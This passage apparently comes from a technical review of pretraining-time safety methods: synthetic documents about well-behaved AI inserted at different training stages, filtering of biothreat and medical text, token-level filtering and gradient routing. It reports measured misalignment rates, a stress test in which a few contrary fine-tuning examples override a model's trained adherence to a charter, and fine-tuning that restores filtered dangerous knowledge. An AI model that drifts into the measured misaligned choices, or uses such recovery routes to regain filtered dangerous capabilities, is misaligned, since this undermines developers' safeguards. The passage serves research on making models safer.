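Adding documents throughout training lowered the average in all three rows, by a mean of 3.0 points, compared with 1.0 for midtraining and 0.8 for the very end. The three models that had documents throughout also have the three lowest averages of all eleven. If the ranking were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 165, though the pattern was noticed only after seeing the results. The documents probably did reduce capabilities somewhat, and the reduction had little to do with whether the AI systems in them behaved well.

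The individual benchmarks are much less consistent. With filtered data, adding the positive documents throughout left ARC-Easy at 84% and PIQA at 66%, each a point higher than without them, while GSM8K fell from 35% to 24%. If the documents damaged a model's grasp of school science or everyday physics, they should have done so with either corpus. The MMLU drop with late documents didn't recur either, and the four other models that had documents late scored 52% or 53%. Since the large losses appear on different benchmarks in different runs, much of their size is probably due to chance. The unfiltered baseline also has the highest average of all eleven models, so part of each gap may exist because that baseline happened to score well.

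### Could the documents have crowded out ordinary text?

If synthetic documents take the place of ordinary text, the model has less ordinary text to learn from. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives an estimate of the damage. Suppose that a share $s$ of the $D$ training tokens is replaced by documents that teach the model nothing about ordinary text. The loss then rises by

$$\Delta L = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\left[(1-s)^{-\beta} - 1\right]$$

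For 550 billion tokens, $B/D^{\beta}$ is about 0.212 nats. With $s = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.28$, the expression in brackets is 0.0028, so the loss rises by about 0.0006 nats and perplexity by 0.06%. Midtraining text may be worth more per token, but even if each token were worth ten ordinary ones, replacing 1% of the 50 billion midtraining tokens would raise the loss by only about 0.0006 nats.

A change this small should not noticeably affect benchmark scores. Held and colleagues assume that a model's error falls as a power of the compute used to train it. With an exponent of 0.3, an invented value that makes scores unusually sensitive to compute, losing 1% of the compute would raise the error on PIQA from 34% to 34.1%. The error on ARC-Easy rose from 15% to 26%, which on the same curve would require cutting compute by a factor of $(26/15)^{1/0.3}$, or about 6. A smaller exponent would make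 this factor larger.

Displacement therefore cannot account for the lower scores, even if every synthetic token took the place of an ordinary one.

### Other explanations

Tice and colleagues suggest that the training data was already close to the best available for these benchmarks. DCLM's developers tuned it on several benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so adding untuned text might make the mixture worse. The losses fit this explanation, since adding documents throughout training lowered scores by an average of about 7 points on those four benchmarks and 1 point on the other three.

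The size of the losses doesn't fit this explanation well. Small changes to a nearly optimal mixture should make very little difference, because performance is almost flat near an optimum. Filtering also changed the mixture far more than the documents did, replacing 9% of the pretraining data, but it lowered the average on the four tuned benchmarks by less than a point. It would be odd if adding 1% did roughly ten times as much harm.

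The researchers also suggest that adding documents throughout training reshuffled the order of the data, which could make one run differ from another as a new random seed does. This reshuffling cannot explain the 6-point drop on MMLU after late insertion, since those models started from the same pretraining checkpoint as the baseline.

A change in how the models handle test formats may explain more. All three multiple-choice tests are among the four tuned benchmarks, so the tuning and format explanations predict similar patterns. The late-insertion models help to distinguish them. On the multiple-choice tests (MMLU, ARC-Easy and PIQA), scores fell by an average of 5.3 points when the documents were inserted during midtraining and 3.7 points when they were inserted at the very end. On the four tests where the model writes its own answer, the average rose by a quarter of a point with midtraining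 insertion and fell by half a point with insertion at the very end. GSM8K, the one tuned benchmark that is not multiple-choice, rose slightly in both cases.

Question format can change scores by this much. Madaan and colleagues found that their models scored almost 12 points higher on MMLU without lettered options than with them. If the added documents made a model slightly worse at picking from a list of options, it could lose 6 or 11 points without forgetting anything. The PIQA results give some support to this explanation. With unfiltered data, the scores for positive and negative documents were within a point of each other at each of the three stages, which suggests that something common to both kinds of document caused the drop. But PIQA scores did not fall in the same way with filtered data, and format alone doesn't explain why GSM8K scores fell when documents were present throughout.

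Measuring the models' loss on ordinary text, or giving them the same questions in a second format, would help show whether they lack knowledge or have trouble with the format. This matters to developers because a little post-training can probably fix trouble with a format, whereas missing knowledge requires more pretraining. Large losses may be avoidable, since OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found no significant difference in general capabilities after training a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents.

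### When to add the documents

Developers would find it much more convenient to add the documents late. They could try several versions without repeating pretraining, or treat a model they already have. Tice and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One added the documents only during midtraining, the last 9% of base-model training. The other trained the finished base model on another billion tokens, half synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining data, which made training about 0.2% longer.

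The table compares misalignment rates on the article questions with the drop in average benchmark score for models trained on unfiltered data. The rates after post-training were measured with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" system prompt.

| Positive documents | Synthetic tokens | Misalignment before post-training | Misalignment after post-training | Benchmark drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 33.5% | – |
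| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 9.3% | 4.6 points |
| Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 13.8% | 2.1 points |
| Very end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 9.4% | 1.9 points |

On these figures, adding the documents at the very end gives the best tradeoff. It used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding them throughout, produced the same misalignment rate after post-training, and reduced benchmark scores by less than half as much. Even half a billion tokens may be more than necessary, since the models generally reached their final misalignment rates early in midtraining.

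After post-training, adding the documents during midtraining did worse than adding them earlier or later. Without a system prompt, the misalignment rate was 24% for midtraining, compared with 13% for adding documents throughout and 15% for adding them at the very end. There is no obvious reason for the middle option to be the worst, and the most likely explanation is that misalignment rates, like benchmark scores, can vary by several points from run to run. With filtered data, the rate after post-training was 7% for adding documents throughout and 12% for adding them at the very end, so early insertion may have a modest advantage that the table does not show.

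The effects of timing and dose are also hard to tell apart, because the model trained on the documents throughout was given about ten times as many of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. It used short first-person comments inserted into the training text, rather than whole documents. In each comment, an AI assistant reflects on the surrounding text in light of a written set of values. The comments made up 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training data. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained with them spread through all 500 billion tokens, and another was trained with the same comments only in the final stage.

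Early insertion was better for values. The model that had the comments from the start chose the misaligned action in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often, and it did better on questions about the written values. Late insertion was as good or slightly better at making the model refuse harmful requests from users trying to trick it. Developers may therefore choose the timing based on which kind of safety they want.

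Minder and colleagues saw a small capability drop at this scale only in the models that had comments in the final stage, including one that had them both early and late. Tice and colleagues found the opposite, that early insertion reduced capabilities more than late insertion. Minder and colleagues suggest that the drop could be random variation or a trade-off in which the model uses some of its capacity to represent the assistant's character instead of facts. They saw no such drop in 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Because the two studies disagree and neither repeated its runs, there is no good evidence yet that timing affects the alignment tax.

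A small share of contrary fine-tuning examples can also override what a model learns from late insertion, a weakness that the misalignment rates do not measure. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million midtraining tokens about following a fictional charter for trading ships. After fine-tuning on examples where the charter and profit favoured the same choice, the model followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter in 13% of those cases. The experiment did not test whether documents spread throughout pretraining would hold up better.

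## Removing harmful documents

Developers can also remove text from the corpus. A model never trained on text about modifying dangerous viruses should be less able to help someone do it. In the two best-documented experiments, filtering reduced models' margin above chance on multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge by a third to a half, with little measurable loss of other capabilities. The loss of useful capabilities depends on how much harmless text the filter removes by mistake and how much the dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge.

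### How a document filter works

The biological-weapons filter of O'Brien and colleagues works in four steps:

1. **Blocklist.** A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on dangerous topics. The researchers kept 6,178 terms that appear mainly in such papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass without further checks.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads each flagged document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is dangerous.
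3. **Threshold.** If any chunk scores above a set probability, the filter removes the whole document.
4. **Replacement.** Other documents fill the gap, so that training lasts as long as before.

The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist flags. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. With the classifier and a threshold of about 1%, the filter removed 4.96% of the midtraining documents. With a threshold of 50%, it removed 2.02% of the midtraining documents and 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

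O'Brien and colleagues report that their whole pipeline used 0.83% of training compute. Running the classifier on both corpora took about 0.25%, and most of the total went to a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote and labelled examples for training the classifier. The use of this model explains most of the difference between the reported 0.83% and the 0.16% given by the formula for the classifier's compute.

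### What the filter's mistakes cost

Precision is the share of removed documents that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes. If harmful documents make up a share $H$ of the corpus and the filter removes a share $R$, then

$$R \times \text{precision} = H \times \text{recall}$$

Suppose a filter removes a fraction $R$ of the corpus, and a fraction $H$ of the corpus is harmful. The harmless text it removes makes up $R(1-\text{precision})$ of the corpus, and the harmful text it misses makes up $H(1-\text{recall})$. Lowering the filter's threshold for removing a document raises recall and usually lowers precision.

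On a test set of about 30,000 documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision on ordinary web text must be lower, because more than a third of the test documents were dangerous and the share in web text is far smaller. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on web text, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. If the dangerous pretraining documents are the 0.94% that scored above 50%, the blocklist's precision was about 11%, and it removed some 30 million of the 410 million pretraining documents by mistake.

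Even with the classifier, the filter removed a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. It also removed a summary of research on lung transplant rejection and a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease.

The subject of the removed text matters more than the amount. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, removing a random 8.4% of 550 billion tokens without replacing them would raise the loss by only about 0.005 nats. Articles about oil prices are easy to replace, but papers on immunology are harder because they come from the small part of the corpus that covers medicine.

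Missed documents are harder to count than wrongly removed ones. The 98% recall was measured mostly on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, but dangerous knowledge also appears in forum posts and in other languages. *DETER* (2026), which used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, points out that missed documents remain available for ordinary training. Fine-tuning its largest filtered model, which has about 1 billion parameters, on roughly 100,000 tokens of medical papers was enough to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The same tokens scattered through pretraining would probably teach the model less, but the result helps explain why a developer might accept many false positives to improve recall.

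### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues tested models for dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on biology relevant to weapons. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version without listed options. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions. The table gives scores in percent for 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens, with one training run each.

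| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Biothreat, options listed | Biothreat, no options | MMLU | PIQA | Lambada | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Blocklist | With classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| With classifier | With classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
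| With classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

When the questions didn't list answer options, every filtered model scored close to chance. When they did, the filtered models beat chance by between half and two thirds as much as the unfiltered model, perhaps because general biology knowledge and test-taking tricks still helped them rule out wrong answers. The test somewhat favours the filter, since the blocklist terms came from a collection that includes the papers behind the questions.

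The paper reports no observed degradation of unrelated abilities, which fits most of the table, but MMLU may be an exception. The two models with only a blocklist in midtraining lost 1.7 and 1.8 points on it, and at this accuracy question sampling alone is unlikely to produce a gap of more than about 1.2 points. The two with a classifier in midtraining lost 0.1 and 1.0. Academic papers make up almost a quarter of the midtraining text, and an imprecise filter could do more damage there than on ordinary web pages. This is only a plausible explanation, because each filter was tested in a single run.

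Filtering probably didn't cause the jump of up to 7 points on Lambada. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 51.9% for the unfiltered model, which shrinks the largest gap to about 2 points. Fine-tuning that model on multiple-choice questions then raised its score by almost 10 points. Without Lambada, the filtered models' averages range from 0.8 points below the baseline to 0.2 above it.

In return, the developer gets protection that is relatively hard to undo. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of dangerous papers. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, had similarly small effects on general benchmarks and gave comparable protection at first, but fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid that protection. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering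 in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attack like the one O'Brien and colleagues ran would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text.

In a broader experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out data related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* compares pairs of models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered datasets with the same number of examples. At the chosen filtering threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Filtering thus reduced the models' margin over guessing, which yields 25%, by 33%, give or take about 6 percentage points. The strictest filter of O'Brien and colleagues achieved a 46% reduction on the full biology exam.

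Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in scores on MMLU or on chemistry and biology questions, or in how well the models predicted prose and code. Mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some filtering thresholds and falling at others. Filtering too aggressively hurt chemistry and biology most, which is expected if false positives come mainly from subjects close to the harmful material.

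The experiment is weaker evidence about large models. The post describes its model only as medium-sized, and the model scored just 33.7% when trained on unfiltered data, which shows that it had little dangerous knowledge for filtering to remove. A more capable model might learn more from the documents that the filter missed.

Choosing a classifier also proved harder than expected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, was the best detector on test documents it had written itself, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94 and used little enough compute to scan the whole corpus. But when the researchers combined the two in a two-step filter, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous questions. They suspect that the test documents differed too much from real pretraining text. If so,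 a developer can discover a bad filter only by training a model on its output, which makes filters more expensive to develop.

With more reliable labels, filtering can have very little effect on retained subjects. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that read protein sequences instead of text. They could identify these proteins from a public database, without inferring a document's subject from its wording. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats at any size. At 650 million parameters, it raised the loss on viral proteins by roughly 0.4 nats.

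### Varying the dose of unsafe images

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of harmful material in small, controlled steps, which none of these studies does, but it used images. The researchers trained four versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator, each on about 8 million pictures, of which 0%, 1.2%, 5% or 9.6% were unsafe. They then used a classifier to check 10,000 images from each model for unsafe content. Nine tenths of the prompts were meant to elicit such content.

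The share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training images to 20.6%, 25.5% and 26.4% as more were included. A second training seed reproduced three of these rates to within 0.4 points. Because the curve flattens, halving heavy contamination lowers the rate very little, while removing the last percent of unsafe images lowers it a lot. On harmless prompts, the rate stayed near 1% at every contamination level.

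Image quality hardly changed. Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real photographs, was 28.1 for the fully filtered model and 27.9 for the model trained on the original data. A score for how well images match their prompts was 0.261 for the filtered model and 0.260 for the unfiltered one. ImageReward, which predicts human preferences, was slightly lower for the filtered model, at −1.226 against −1.191. A large drop in quality would have been surprising, since the filter removed only 1.2% of the training images.

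A stricter filter removed far more images for a smaller gain in safety. Friedrich and colleagues discarded every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, which removed another 14.7% of the pool and lowered the unsafe rate from 16.6% to 13.6%. They suggest that the generator can compose unsafe scenes from individually safe pictures. If language models can likewise combine individually safe facts into something dangerous, then past some point a stricter filter would discard more data without making the model much safer.

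### What developers disclose

Developers of widely used models rarely publish figures like these. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, two open-weight models from August 2025, mentions that the company filtered harmful content from the pretraining data with filters reused from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the same models, adds that OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions safety classifiers and the removal of personal information, again without amounts.

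More recent reports are not necessarily more specific about filtering. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The report is about 150 pages long and includes a count of the 99 recorded failures during one reinforcement learning run, but it has only one paragraph on safety filtering. That paragraph covers duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and omits both the share of text removed and the effect on capability. Reflection leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

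In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) criticize model cards for often omitting how much data developers filtered and how much compute they used to filter it. These omissions make conflicting results hard to explain. For example, filtering worked for O'Brien and colleagues, but another team found one implementation ineffective in gpt-oss.

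Few developers would pay to train a second full-size model on unfiltered data just to measure how filtering affects its capabilities. They could still publish the share of text they removed and results from pairs of smaller models trained with and without filtering, as Anthropic did in part.

### When harmful and useful knowledge overlap

Knowledge about biological weapons is well suited to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, and less well on general tendencies such as toxicity.

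Cybersecurity is a harder case. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, which is closely intertwined with defence. Measuring precision and recall requires labelling each document as either harmful or useful, but a report explaining how a vulnerability works is both. Even a perfect classifier would have to keep the report, which could help attackers, or remove it, which could make the model worse at defence. Better classifiers reduce the capabilities lost to a bioweapons filter because they remove fewer irrelevant documents, but they can't do much about text that attackers and defenders both need.

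Filtering is also less effective when the remaining documents overlap with the removed ones. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained 26-million-parameter models, with three seeds each, on children's stories from which they had removed certain topics. A filtered model still predicted stories about deadlines, one of the removed topics, as well as an unfiltered model did after 65% of its training, because it had learned most of what it needed from the remaining stories. On the stories that stayed in, filtering hurt performance about as much as a 4% cut in compute.

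The same researchers filtered cybersecurity papers from the training data of larger models and found that performance on the retained subjects fell little. But those papers amounted to about 40 million tokens, and the models still trained on a large collection of ordinary code. A developer who wanted to remove the ability to attack computer systems would probably have to remove some of that code as well. This could make the model worse at programming, one of the main things people use language models for.

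One option is to give different users different models. With filtering alone, five combinations of permitted subjects require five complete training runs. Roland and colleagues instead add small modules to a single network, train each one on a sensitive subject, and switch it off for users who should not have access. In their five-way test, this produced results close to those of filtering with about a fifth of the training compute.

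For models that run on the developer's own servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which trusted users can connect the filtered model to a restricted database. This could work because their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. It would supply missing facts better than missing skills, so it would be less useful for hacking, much of which is skill.

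A finer filter would help with documents that are only partly harmful. Removing a whole textbook because of one harmful chapter wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford try to avoid this loss by filtering individual tokens.

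## Filtering single tokens and the effect of scale

Rathi and Radford compared token filters with document filters on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Token filters did less damage to a neighbouring subject for the same loss of unwanted knowledge. Both kinds of filter reduced the unwanted knowledge more as training compute grew. It is less clear how far these results extend to dangerous subjects and much larger models.

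### Medicine as a stand-in

Small models know too little about weapons for a test to show whether a filter removed anything. Rathi and Radford therefore tried to remove medical knowledge, which small models can partly learn, while keeping knowledge of biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and infectious disease as medicine, but not psychology, public health or non-medical genetics. They trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal ratio.

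About 77% of documents in this corpus contained at least one medical token. A document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore discards about as much non-medical text as medical text, and it still leaves medical sentences in the documents it keeps.

### How the tokens get their labels

Filtering tokens requires a label for every token, and nobody has a large corpus labelled that way. Rathi and Radford made the labels in three steps:

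1. **Find medical features.** They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Other language models described each feature and picked out the medical ones, which left about 600.
2. **Label a sample.** A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above the mean). The label then spread to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity, so that it covered whole phrases and not just technical terms.
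3. **Train a cheap classifier.** Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would cost too much, so they trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" could belong to medicine or to computing.

The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web text. ModernBERT-large, a bigger general-purpose model, reached 0.81.

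### Loss masking and token removal

Suppose that a document contains the sentence "The founder died of tuberculosis in 1890", and the classifier marks "tuberculosis" as medical. With loss masking, the model still reads the whole sentence, but the training procedure ignores how well it predicted the marked word. With token removal, a placeholder also replaces the word, so the model has to predict "in 1890" after "The founder died of" and a blank. Both methods minimise

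$$-\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}_{<i})$$

where $m_i$ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others, and $\tilde{x}_{<i}$ is the text that the model has read so far. Under loss masking, $\tilde{x}$ is the original text. Under removal, it contains the placeholders.

Masking keeps sentences coherent, which should help the model learn the harmless parts. But the model can still learn something about tuberculosis from the words that follow it. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

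### Token filters against document filters

Rathi and Radford compared token filters with document filters at different levels of strictness. They trained 521-million-parameter models on data from which the filters had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then measured loss on medical and biology papers. When a token filter and a document filter raised the medical loss equally, the token filter raised the biology loss less.

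They then trained models of every size and converted the medical losses into compute slowdowns. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal.

A 7,000-fold slowdown means that an unfiltered model could have predicted medical papers as well as the token-filtered model with one 7,000th of the training compute. The 1.8-billion-parameter model took about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations to train. One 7,000th of that would train a compute-optimal model of about 22 million parameters. By the same arithmetic, the document-filtered model matched an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters.

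The exact size of the 7,000-fold slowdown is uncertain because calculating it probably required extrapolating beyond the data. The smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million parameters and used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute. The 30-fold figure is well within the measured range.

Both slowdowns grew with compute, because medical loss fell more slowly for filtered models than for unfiltered ones. If the unfiltered loss falls as $C^{-b}$ and the filtered loss as $C^{-b_f}$, then

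$$\text{slowdown} \propto C^{\,1 - b_f/b}$$

If $b_f$ were half of $b$, for example, ten times the compute would make the slowdown about three times as large. The filtered models still get better at predicting medical text as they grow, but they fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size.

### How much knowledge the slowdown represents

Loss on medical papers probably overstates how much knowledge the filter removed. A model that never had to predict medical words will give them very low probabilities, whatever else it knows. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that masking has an advantage on this measure because it acts directly on the loss, so they also tested their largest models with questions.

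On two medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, the filtered models scored near chance. The models also answered common health questions in their own words. A language model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model's (the paper's text and chart disagree on the factor). One model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The document-filtered model also got worse, but by less.

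Fine-tuning gives a smaller estimate of the gap between the two kinds of filter than compute slowdown does. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. The model trained with token removal needed roughly nine times as many tokens as the document-filtered one, although its compute slowdown was more than 200 times as large. *DETER*, which repeated both filters on models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, found that token filtering required only about twice as many tokens at the largest size. Its token-filtered model matched the unfiltered one after 230,000 tokens, about 0.001% of the number used in pretraining.

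But matching the loss did not restore most of the missing knowledge. In *DETER*'s 521-million-parameter model, token filtering had raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 2.64 nats. After fine-tuning restored the loss on medical papers to the unfiltered level, the loss on those answers was still 2.34 nats higher than without filtering, apparently because the model had learned the style of medical papers before it learned much of their content.

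### The cost to other subjects

Rathi and Radford found no noticeable drop on the parts of MMLU that cover the humanities, social sciences and non-biomedical sciences. Biology scores fell slightly with token filtering. The filtered models also did very slightly worse on a test of everyday instructions, in a comparison that used one seed.

They present these results only in charts, but *DETER* provides numbers. Its document filter removed 20% of the corpus. Its token filter hid 15% of tokens in the smaller models and 20% in the largest. The table shows the change in loss, in nats, compared with an unfiltered model. Each model had one pretraining run. The answer columns show the loss on the correct answers to exam questions.

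| Parameters | Filter | General text | Biology answers | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document | −0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 113 million | Token | +0.02 | +0.80 | +2.39 |
| 521 million | Document | −0.02 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
| 521 million | Token | +0.03 | +0.72 | +2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | Document | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| 1.03 billion | Token | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |

The token filter raised both medical loss and biology loss about twice as much as the document filter did. For each nat of medical loss, both filters added about 0.3 nats of biology loss. This suggests that the advantage of token filtering depends on the classifier and on how biology is measured. It doesn't refute the comparison at 521 million parameters, because *DETER* tried only one strictness per filter at each size, and a document filter strict enough to match the token filter on medicine might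 have harmed biology more than the token filter did.

The general-text column matters more to a developer. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a loss increase of 0.06 nats at this size equals losing about 35% of the training compute. Learning from 20% fewer tokens would explain a little over half of the increase. Gaps in the text and wrongly hidden words may account for the rest. The document-filtered model had no such increase because other documents replaced those removed. Rathi and Radford set their filter less strictly, at a level that hides about 9% of tokens in *DETER*'s version, so their increase in general-text loss should have been smaller.

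### Errors in the labels

To test how much labelling mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Adding a few more errors made filtering much less effective, but further errors made less difference once the error rate was high.

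A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more strictly. A strict threshold removes nearly all the medical text and a smaller share of everything else. A large enough model can then learn the other subjects from what remains, and in these experiments the tradeoff between medicine and other subjects improved with scale. But the strict filters made models of a given size worse at everything, so the developer needs more compute to make up for the bad labels.

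Token classifiers were also better than document classifiers at overcoming flawed training labels. When a deliberately weak classifier labelled the training data for a stronger one, the stronger token classifier outperformed the weak one, but the stronger document classifier did worse than the weak one that labelled its data. Labelling whole sentences or documents and applying that label to every token in them worked almost as well as labelling tokens individually, although the disadvantage grew with model size. This matters for dangerous subjects, where detailed labels may be hard to get.

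Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a developer who filtered only the later data to save money would lose most of the benefit.

### Teaching filtered models to refuse

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity.

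Rathi and Radford tested this with three seeds by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The loss-masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model failed to learn the distinction and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

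The researchers suggest that the model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This is easier than judging toxicity, since toxic messages mostly use ordinary words. In line with this, small token-filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole subject, but probably not to refuse only its dangerous parts.

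### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Developers can train a model on unfiltered text but confine the harmful knowledge to a part of the network that they can delete. This could limit the damage from harmful text that a classifier misses.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced this approach. During training, each example produces a gradient, which determines how to adjust every parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so that chosen examples change only chosen parameters. In one experiment, the researchers routed the word "California" to a single internal dimension of a 303-million-parameter model. The words "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became strongly associated with that dimension, although they had not been routed there. Because of this effect, which the researchers call absorption, routing the labelled examples of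 a subject can draw in unlabelled ones too. When only part of the unwanted text was labelled, routing left a 28-million-parameter model with less knowledge of the subject than filtering did.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and measured its drawbacks. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters. The researchers switched off the reserved parameters for a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

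The table gives the share of training compute lost on each kind of text, based on three runs per method. The neighbouring subjects are medicine, chemistry and the environment. A negative number means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and its neighbours | 96% | 67% | −15% |
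| Confine biology, then delete it | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better on general knowledge because a larger share of the same training compute went to general text. Confining biology was equivalent to losing 5% of compute on general knowledge (the paper elsewhere gives 6%) and 38% on neighbouring subjects, where simply filtering out biology articles lost 7%. Confining biology slowed learning of biology 100-fold, compared with 20-fold for filtering.

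With these settings, the undeleted model would disappoint developers who hoped to keep it for trusted users, because even before deletion it did as poorly on biology as a model trained with 85% less compute. With looser settings, the equivalent loss of compute was 30% before deletion and still 88% after it.

The method does tolerate missing labels well. Shilov and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. When they left 144 million tokens of the Spanish text unlabelled, a fifth of the total, the final model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. A filter would have let the model learn from all 144 million. The method's leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

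The modular method of Roland and colleagues, which also uses gradient routing, had a similar advantage at 400 million parameters. With half the labels missing, the filtered model did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training, while the modular model did only as well as one 60% of the way through. On general text, the modular method was equivalent to losing about 4% of training compute, and filtering to losing about 1%. Developers with good labels therefore have little reason to use localization, but those who expect to miss much of the harmful text may find it worthwhile.

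### Will the effect keep growing?

Roland and colleagues offer the best independent evidence that filtering becomes more effective with scale. They trained compute-optimal models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and filtered out material on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. As the models grew, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on these subjects but stayed close to them on everything else. The two largest sizes had one run each.

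They suggest, plausibly, that this is because most of what a small model learns from a physics paper is general English, which it can get from any text. A large model has already learned the English, so more of its improvement comes from the physics, which a filtered model can't learn.

But these slowdowns were far smaller than 7,000-fold. At 200 million parameters, their modular model, which behaves much like a filtered one, had a slowdown of about 1.4-fold on the removed subjects. Those subjects made up only 1% of the training data, so the unfiltered model had learned little about them for filtering to remove. They also measured slowdown along a single model's training run instead of across models of different sizes. The trend thus has the same direction in several subjects, but its size depends heavily on the subject and the measure.

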